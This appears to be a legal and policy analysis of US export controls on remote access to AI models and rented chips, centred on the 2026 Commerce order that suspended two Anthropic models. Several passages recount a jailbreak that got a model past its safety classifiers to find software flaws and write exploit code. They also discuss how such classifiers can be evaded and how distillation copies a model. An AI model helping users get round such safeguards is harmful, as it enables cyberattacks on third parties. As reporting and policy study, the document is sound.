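The check flags 10,890 accounts, but only 900, or about 8%, belong to barred users. If the developer closes every flagged account, it cuts off about 11 innocent customers for each barred one. A check that required stronger evidence would flag fewer innocent customers but usually miss more barred ones.

The developer could have staff review the flagged accounts first. At half an hour each, that would take about 5,400 hours, or three people working for most of a year. A large developer can afford this, so false alarms don't make screening hopeless. But the reviewers need better information than the first check used. If the check flagged a company because an incomplete register left its owner unclear, the developer would have to ask for documents, and some honest customers would leave instead of sending them. Barred users would also keep opening new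 accounts during the review.

The 100 accounts that the check missed can matter too. At the average of 1,160 exchanges per account in Anthropic's June disclosure, they could produce 116,000 exchanges, more than three-quarters of the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. A hacker might need only one account. A model developer therefore can't rely on identity checks alone, and needs safeguards that work regardless of who the user is.

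The figures look much better for large chip rentals. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 customers that each rent at least 1,000 chips, and 100 of them are barred. A check with the same accuracy would catch 90 of the barred customers and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so about 91% of its flags would be right. The share of barred customers is an assumption, but they plausibly make up more of the market for large rentals than of the general public using a chatbot. More importantly, 1,000 customers are few enough that the company could skip the automated check and have someone investigate each one.

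The operator would also have more to investigate, since a customer that size may have engineers who call it every week. The customer can't easily replace a closed account the next morning. It also can't easily split the job into hundreds of small rentals, because the chips that train a large model have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. A barred company could still rent a few dozen chips unnoticed, but that matters much less.

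The harder problem with rentals is that the operator may not want to know who its customers are. Indosat presumably knew that a Shanghai company would use the 2,300 chips in Jakarta, and no rule at the time gave it a reason to refuse. If officials are right to suspect Megaspeed, the company that should have screened the customers was itself selling them access. Voluntary reporting would have done little in either case. A duty to check customers might have worked in Jakarta if the operator had risked losing its supply of chips by ignoring the results.

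## Whether using a model or chip over a network is an export

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two models, treating a foreigner's use of a model as an export of that model. If that interpretation is right, BIS already has much of the power that the Remote Access Security Act would give it. Most lawyers who examined the order doubted that interpretation, though Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face.

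The question is difficult partly because it is unclear what would be exported. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, suggested three candidates: the model's weights, the act of producing an answer, and the capability itself. BIS's definitions fit the weights fairly well but fit the other two badly.

### What the regulations count as an export

Apart from special rules for spacecraft and encryption, the EAR's definition of an export covers items that leave the United States and deemed exports, which require a release of technology or source code. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use another item, such as the drawings for a turbine blade. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source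 code, or receives either one orally or in writing.

When a model hosted in Virginia answers a prompt from Shenzhen, the model isn't sent abroad, because its weights stay in Virginia. An Indian engineer in California who uses the same chatbot sees no weights or source code, so it is also hard to say that either has been released to the engineer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that access to the file of weights, such as an Indian engineer at Anthropic might have, is probably a release of technology. The June order therefore had a stronger legal basis for restricting some of Anthropic's staff than for restricting its customers. Rozenshtein pointed out that those staff might include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

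The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote these definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed. Even glancing at a machine does not necessarily reveal how to build it. BIS also wrote that the Export Administration Regulations "do not control services as such", except when Americans help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons, or when someone services an item involved in an export violation.

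### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS has addressed cloud services most directly in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about its own plans.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that renting out computing power is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took away. It would be exporting if it sent the customer a controlled program or a nonpublic manual. It would also need a license if it knew that its service would directly help with certain weapons.

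The second opinion, from 2011, dealt with the provider's own employees. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS's view was that a cloud company does not make deemed exports merely by employing foreign computer staff.

The third opinion covers the situation closest to a hosted model. A company planned an online store whose customers would use programs on its servers instead of downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found that this would not be an export of software, even if a foreign government used encryption software that BIS restricted. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context", without explaining when.

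Companies have widely relied on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website when Mayer Brown wrote about the June order. But BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and no one in 2014 was asking about a program that could write attack code on request. BIS regulations also caution against treating an advisory opinion as a ruling on whether an item is subject to the EAR.

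BIS could also try to change the definition, since its regulations may cover less than Congress authorized. But it would have to amend the regulations to do so, and the June order was a letter issued under the regulations as they stood.

The 2009 opinion fits rented chips almost exactly. BIS might still be able to control the rental of a chip in Malaysia, because the EAR also cover a change in an item's "end use or end user" within a foreign country, and a new tenant could count as a new end user. But the tenant never receives the chip, and BIS has called what the operator provides a service. The argument wouldn't work at all for a chip in Virginia, because the chip isn't in a foreign country.

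BIS has long had an easier way to regulate rentals by attaching conditions when the hardware is exported. The 2009 opinion discusses a license exception that allowed computers to be exported but barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or remotely. BIS conceded that the condition was impractical where a cloud service spread each job over many machines and nobody could tell which one a user was on. That would be much less of a problem if a company rented the same 2,000 chips for three months.

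### The case for calling access an export

The government could argue that distillation turns access into a slow transfer of the model. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported, some involving millions of exchanges, lend this argument some support. Fear of distillation may have helped prompt the June order. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it, but Anthropic said that nobody had raised the matter with it.

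Harvard Law Review compares answering a prompt to handing over object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the Review argues, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use the answers to distill the model.

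That answer works for the Indian engineer in California but is incomplete for the engineer in Shenzhen, because sending object code abroad is an export. A better answer for users abroad is that distillation doesn't move the American model. The Shenzhen company trains a new set of weights on text, and only the text has crossed the border, so BIS would have to show that the text itself was controlled. The distillation argument also doesn't justify the June order, since someone who asks three questions a week isn't copying anything.

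Rozenshtein suggests a way to control some of the text a model produces. A reply explaining how to exploit a flaw might be "technology", because someone could need that information to develop or use hacking software that BIS controls. The reply reaches the user, so the government would not have to show that access reveals the model. Working attack code would be an even clearer case, since it is software and it leaves the country.

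This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a much narrower control than the one the department imposed. Most replies have nothing to do with controlled items, and information that is already published is outside the EAR. The department required a license for the models as a whole, and according to Mayer Brown it never identified the controlled items that the models would help someone develop, produce or use. Harvard Law Review adds that a reply nobody has yet requested is at most something a user could access.

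To justify a ban on all foreign use because some replies are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those replies. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method for getting past Fable's safeguards made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said the method had exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find.

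A provision that BIS added in December 2024 might give the government another argument. Under it, a software key, which lets a customer use a program or machine, needs the same license as the program or machine itself. A password for a hosted model or a rented chip arguably serves the same purpose. But the provision seems to assume that the customer has received the product. For instance, a license for the product also covers its key, and one rule deals with customers whom BIS blacklists after the first export. If BIS had meant to cover every password for an online service, it would have been reversing three opinions without mentioning them.

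The broad reading would also affect many companies besides AI developers. Businesses build models into their sales software and coding tools, which often send prompts automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that these companies might be making deemed exports whenever foreign employees or contractors used such tools. An American retailer with a Canadian on its sales team could need a license to let that employee use another company's chatbot.

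### The two provisions behind the June order

The department cited one section of ECRA and one of the EAR. Both let it require a license for an export, but neither makes remote access an export.

The first was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA's section 1758 on emerging and foundational technologies. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That describes an is-informed letter quite well, so the department had good grounds for using one.

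The department had weaker grounds for using one on these models. The section covers technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a period for public comment. The department could reply that it had already identified a broader class of AI technology that included the models. It would then have to show that the class covered finished models and not just the know-how for making them. Congress also told the secretary to set the level of control after considering which countries face export restrictions, who might use the technology and for what. A bar on every foreigner might meet that requirement, but it looks like a decision that gave those factors little weight.

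According to Mayer Brown, the second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

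The department's best defense of a worldwide bar under this provision would be that spies can hide their identities. Chinese military intelligence could open an account through a front company in France, and Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality. BIS restricts chip sales to middlemen in third countries for a similar reason. But the order also covered people who posed no obvious risk of diversion, such as a Canadian working in Anthropic's offices. According to Harvard Law Review, the department didn't say in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

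Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter became public, notes that BIS has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Many of those letters came before public restrictions on the same companies. By contrast, the June order covered every foreign national.

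The department had a firmer basis for a narrower order. ECRA covers some of what Americans do for foreign military and intelligence services, even when they export nothing. The department could have used that power to bar Anthropic from serving Chinese military intelligence, or accounts that BIS had linked to it, but not to cut off a French bank.

### Informational materials and free speech

The department also had to deal with the exemption for informational materials in IEEPA, the sanctions statute. ECRA applies IEEPA's exemptions both to the emerging-technology power, in section 4817(b)(4), and to BIS's general export powers, so citing section 744.22 as well would not have avoided them. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore seems to be wrong in treating the exemption as a limit on sanctions that the EAR lack.

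The exemption therefore applies to the kind of order the department issued, but it is much less clear that it protects a hosted model. Its examples include books, films and news feeds. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions rules protect informational materials that already exist. A chatbot's reply is text, so it looks like information in the ordinary sense, but the chatbot writes it only after the user asks. The model exists beforehand, but the user never receives it. A developer that publishes its weights avoids this problem because the downloader gets a file that was finished before the request.

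The government could also invoke the exception for information that is "otherwise controlled", but that exception still depends on repealed law. The ENFORCE Act would have widened the exception.

The EAR's exclusion for published software looks less useful to Anthropic. Harvard Law Review calls it a "plausible out" because so many people could use Fable. But BIS counts software as published only when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and Anthropic's users couldn't get a copy of Fable.

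There is also a constitutional argument against a ban, which would interfere with people's use of chatbots to learn and to write. The government would answer that it was restricting a tool for what it does, not for any opinion in its replies. The EAR already make a similar distinction for encryption source code, which is outside the regulations when printed in a book but generally subject to them when stored on a disk. Hoefer reads the encryption disputes of the 1990s as settling that the government can control intangible code.

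That would help the government defend a control on attack code. It would help less with a ban on every use of a general-purpose model, since most of the writing and research the ban stopped had nothing to do with hacking. Americans have a stronger claim than foreigners abroad, who generally can't invoke the First Amendment. But the order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, and the government could argue that they lost access because of how the company chose to comply.

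### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation technology company and Anthropic customer, took these questions to court before Anthropic did, suing the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it.

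Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA allows, and that Fable and its replies were informational materials. The first claim is stronger, for the reasons above. It was also the kind of claim Legion needed, because ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary law on court review of federal agencies. A company challenging a decision has to show that BIS lacked the power to make it or that it violated the Constitution, not just that it was a poor decision.

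Legion probably had enough of a stake to sue. The government could object that Anthropic, not the Commerce Department, had cut off access for Legion's American staff, but the order directly covered Legion's employees in Canada.

The case was pending when Mayer Brown described it on June 30, and the department lifted the order at about that time. The government could then ask for dismissal because there was no longer an order to vacate. Legion could reply that the department could issue another, and courts are sometimes reluctant to dismiss a case just because the defendant has stopped doing something it might resume. The withdrawal did not settle whether the order had been lawful. Another developer that received a similar letter would have much the same choice as Anthropic, which was to comply at once or risk heavy penalties to test a theory that BIS's own opinions support.

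### What the Remote Access Security Act implies

Critics of the order also point to the Remote Access Security Act. Rozenshtein writes that the House thought the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online. Mayer Brown goes a little further, saying the bill "reflects a legislative judgment" that BIS would need more authority.

The inference is reasonable but not very strong. Only the House has passed the bill, so Congress as a whole has made no judgment. Legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about a power that may already exist. In the January debate, Representative Amo complained that existing law doesn't *explicitly* cover remote access, which is consistent with either view. The members who spoke were thinking mainly about rented chips, so their votes are weak evidence of what they believed about chatbots. If the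 bill fails, both sides will be able to cite the failure as support.

BIS's own record is better evidence. BIS told companies in 2009 and again in 2014 that using an item remotely was not an export of that item, and its 2016 definition of "release" fits those answers. Even in November 2026, after the June order, it regulated rented chips by requiring a license to export the hardware, not a license to log in. BIS may have chosen that method because it was easier to enforce, but the method also let BIS avoid defending the theory behind the June order.

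### China's draft controls

China has proposed a distinction much like the one in BIS's opinions. In October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If the United States had the same rule, Anthropic might need a license to copy Fable to a server in Singapore but not to answer a prompt from Paris.

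The draft has no bearing on what "export" means in American law, but it shows that a government worried about losing AI technology can control a model without controlling its use. That suits a country whose companies want foreign customers, because they can sell access to a hosted model abroad while keeping its weights at home. It also leaves distillation uncontrolled, but this matters less for China than it would for the United States. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a foreign rival can download them and has little need to train a copy on their answers.

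## What happened when Commerce barred foreigners from two Anthropic models

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an executive order that took a voluntary approach to the same problem. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days from June 2 to design a review of models with strong hacking abilities. A developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

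Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That means only that the order itself creates no such requirement. A later clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, including ECRA.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, before the review existed. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing members for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the model from helping with hacking. In the company's recent tests, Mythos had written code exploiting a known flaw in the core of Windows in 31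 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the launch date several times and that nobody had objected. The day after the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of powerful models by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

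### From a jailbreak report to a shutdown

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards. The jailbreak led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies also contacted officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, its warning is harder to dismiss as an attack by a competitor.

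Officials first spent hours on Friday asking Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic kept them running. Some later accounts, such as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), link the 90-minute deadline to the export order instead. If the Anthropic source is right, the deadline came hours before the order, and officials at that point wanted the models withdrawn from everyone, including Americans.

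Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

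Lutnick cited the risk of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic found no details in the letter and inferred that a jailbreak had prompted it.

Anthropic had to obey the order at once and could not identify its foreign users that evening, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. The letter did not tell it to cut off Americans, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the shutdown the "net effect" of the order. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, whether they were in California or London.

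Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees with Christakis that officials wanted the models offline for Americans too. Friday's phone calls support that view, as does an official's remark, which Transformer quotes from Axios, that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. If officials were aiming for the shutdown, the episode is poor evidence of how well a control on foreign users works, because nobody tried to run one.

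### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday, June 15. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

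Fable 5 stayed under the original order, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. This makes some sense if the purpose is to control who uses a model, since officials can check 100 institutions but not everyone who opens a chatbot. The June 26 list was the closest the episode came to a working access control, but it took two weeks to arrive, and the foreign members of Project Glasswing still lacked access when it did.

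Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Spencer Fane, his letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The letter includes no criteria for doing so and no appeal procedure.

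Anthropic described its side of the bargain in more detail. When a new model is a material advance in an area that matters for national security, Anthropic will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It will also tell officials about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing members could have Mythos 5. The department evidently still had an informal say in that decision, even though the license requirement was gone by then.

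### What the government got out of it

Defenders of the order can point to its speed. Anthropic had turned down a request to withdraw the models, but Fable was offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Eighteen days later the government had a repaired safeguard and a set of promises. Lutnick said the two sides had spent the time ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials blamed Anthropic for making the order necessary. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes one official on the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". A week after the order, however, Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" in response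 to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

The repaired safeguard is a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but concedes that it is probably impossible to protect a model against every such technique. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. A user who tries the technique today may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards prevent it.

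Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair account of their view, it is awkward for the department, because its secretary had treated those safeguards as grounds for a worldwide ban.

The commitments may matter more than the classifier because they cover future models. It is hard to say how much the order added to them. Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing before release for nearly two years, and two days before the letter Amodei had asked for mandatory tests. The voluntary framework was due within weeks anyway. But Anthropic had not shown any willingness to pull a released model because officials asked it to, and the order changed that.

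The government may also have wanted time to strengthen American defenses. The June 2 executive order gave several agencies 30 days to prioritize protecting government computers, and Lutnick lifted the controls two days before that deadline. No official has publicly connected the two dates, so this is a guess. It would explain why the government let the same underlying model back on the market with one new classifier. But the controls also took Mythos away from people who were working on those defenses.

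### Whether GPT-5.5 could do the same

Critics object that the department removed two models but left equally capable ones on sale, especially OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic made this point on the night of the shutdown, and on June 30 it described tests in which it gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of exploit code.

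Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though the security professionals who wrote to the Commerce Department made a similar claim about Kimi. If the result is right, the order did nothing to keep the abilities described in Amazon's report from foreign spies. Adding GPT-5.5 to the order would not have helped either, because Lutnick could not make Moonshot withdraw Kimi.

GPT-5.5 may still have been less dangerous than Mythos. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in one of ten attempts. Cody notes that Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, had done so more often, but he cites GPT-5.5's result to show that the same broad capability was available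 elsewhere.

That gap matters less if an attacker can keep trying. Someone with a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so a patient group could make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. Against a real company, though, each failure might alert the defenders. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the true success rate precisely.

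The two sides were comparing different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had extracted from Fable with what other models would do. Officials seem to have been considering what Fable might do if its safeguards failed completely. One official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic's answer depends on the design of its classifiers, which block requests that are clearly or possibly harmful and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A jailbreak may get only those probably harmless requests through, and Anthropic says this is what Amazon's did. A universal jailbreak would be more dangerous because it would unlock a whole class of harmful behavior. Testers from Anthropic, the American and British governments and private organizations had spent thousands of hours on Fable before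 its launch without finding one.

Officials could argue that a minor jailbreak within days of the launch was a sign that someone might soon find a more serious one. That concern also applied to the Fable 5 that returned on July 1, because the new classifier did little about jailbreaks that nobody had discovered yet. On the public evidence, either the danger was narrower than a worldwide ban implied, or the government accepted a risk in July that it had rejected in June.

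Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much they let a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak Amazon discovered would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help officials decide whether a jailbreak warrants a phone call or a ban, but they would need to do some of the scoring themselves, since a developer has good reason to rate its own failures as minor.

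### A request to OpenAI instead of an order

No other developer is publicly known to have received an order like the one sent to Anthropic. Is-informed letters are private, so an order concerning an unreleased model could have stayed secret, but it would be hard to hide an order that suddenly made a popular model unavailable. The Information reported in June that the restriction was "unlikely" to spread to other companies, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

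Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the next powerful model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed. Around 20 approved companies got GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day some Americans regained access to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9.

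This was far less disruptive than what happened to Anthropic. The public waited about two weeks for a new product, and no one lost a service they already relied on for their work. It was also not an export control, because the approved list limited Americans as much as foreigners.

A White House official denied that the government had cleared the launch, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". That is legally true, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor decline a request and lose its two best models the same day. After the June order, someone familiar with the matter had told Axios that "Companies will not screw with the White House," describing the order as a de facto licensing regime. The official who spoke of the Mythos bar had also said any model at or above it would have to go through the administration.

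Hostility toward Anthropic may also explain the difference in treatment. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or from a wish to hurt a company the administration disliked. The evidence doesn't settle this. The warnings from Amazon and other companies were real, and Anthropic refused a request where OpenAI complied with one. But Commerce never published a standard, so it cannot easily show that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

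### Questions from Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would have to do to get the order lifted.

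Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, answered some of this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said there had been no interagency review and none was required, because is-informed letters, unlike licenses, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

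His account does not fully explain the timing. Amazon called on Thursday night, and by early Friday afternoon the government was demanding a shutdown. The center either assessed the jailbreak in well under a day or relied on what it knew about the model before the launch, when nobody had objected. Kessler's answer on interagency review also covers only the letter, but the House members had asked about the separate process by which the government must identify an emerging technology before using one of the powers that Lutnick cited.

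Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler answered that developers who skipped the review had now seen that BIS has "tools" at its disposal to restrict a model's spread. This is probably the most candid official statement of what the June order achieved. It also gives considerable support to those who call the voluntary framework compulsory.

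Five Democratic senators followed with a letter on August 3, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They agreed that the government "cannot be passive" about such models, and wanted Congress to write a law with public standards. Their questions included what legal authority the administration has to demand changes to a model under threat of export controls, and how it records those demands. These questions are relevant to the new classifier, because Anthropic changed how a product works for all its users, including Americans, to get an export rule lifted.

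Anthropic doesn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected in June that this power should come from a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown points to a more modest step that needs no new law. BIS could publish a control in a holding category for items not yet on the main list, and state the technical features that bring a model under it. Developers would then know before a launch whether the control covered their models.

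### The bill on is-informed letters

In April, two months before Anthropic received an is-informed letter, Representative McCaul, the sponsor of the ENFORCE Act, introduced a bill to limit such letters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 1, and Senators Kevin Cramer (R-ND) and Andy Kim (D-NJ) introduced a companion bill. As of June 23, the House bill was awaiting a vote in the full House, according to *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (O'Kane, 2026). Cramer's office says the legislation would require letters to go through the standard interagency process, and each letter would end within 60 days unless BIS published the restriction behind it.

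As introduced, McCaul's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), does less than that. The interagency process applies to any license "considered pursuant to an is-informed letter", so the State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say if Anthropic applied for a license, but not in Lutnick's decision to send the letter. The 60 days run from the day BIS issues a license or other authorization, not from the day it sends the letter. If BIS sent a letter and then approved nothing, the 60 days might never start, so the strictest letters could last the longest. Congress could fix both problems with minor edits to the bill.

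Even the stronger version that Cramer's office describes would not have shortened the June order, which lasted only 18 days. A review before the letter went out might have made more difference, because the Defense Department could have said that its own National Security Agency was testing Mythos. But a review would have taken time, and officials that Friday were acting as though they had only hours.

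## What the November 2026 rule on rented chips does without a new law

The Commerce Department published a rule on rented chips on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so companies already have to obey it but can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027. For Anthropic's models, the department had instead sent one company a private letter that took effect within hours.

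The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. (Under an executive order, BIS now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

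The department was under pressure. Stan reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting to the affair with the former Megaspeed executive. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

### Who needs a license

Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, but generally not to send them to a Malaysian data center that would rent them to that company. Under the rule's new section 744.24, an exporter now also needs a license if it knows that a data center abroad will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to or for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

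Under the rule, the customer's home country matters, not the data center's location. The summary line of *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mistakenly puts the data centers in the embargoed countries.

The control covers "direct or indirect access", so adding a reseller in Singapore between the operator and the Shenzhen company doesn't avoid it. It also doesn't seem to depend on the customer being far from the machines. Unlike the House's Remote Access Security Act, it would cover the four engineers who flew to Malaysia even if they sat beside the machines.

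An exporter needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the Chinese customer at the time of the transaction. The Export Administration Regulations define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS also expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed places directly or indirectly own or control them. Even so, Nvidia might honestly believe that a Malaysian operator was buying chips for local banks, and so lack that knowledge.

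The rule deals with this by also covering later changes of use. If the operator does buy the chips for banks but signs up the Shenzhen company two years later, that counts as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator itself needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale. The duty therefore falls on the operator, which is the company most likely to know about a large customer and could hardly claim ignorance of one.

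The boldest part of the rule requires a foreign company to get BIS's permission before renting out machines it already owns. That is much of what the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS do. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. If an operator challenged the rule, BIS would have to reconcile it with that position. Its best answer would be that it is regulating what the operator does with the chip, not the service the tenant receives.

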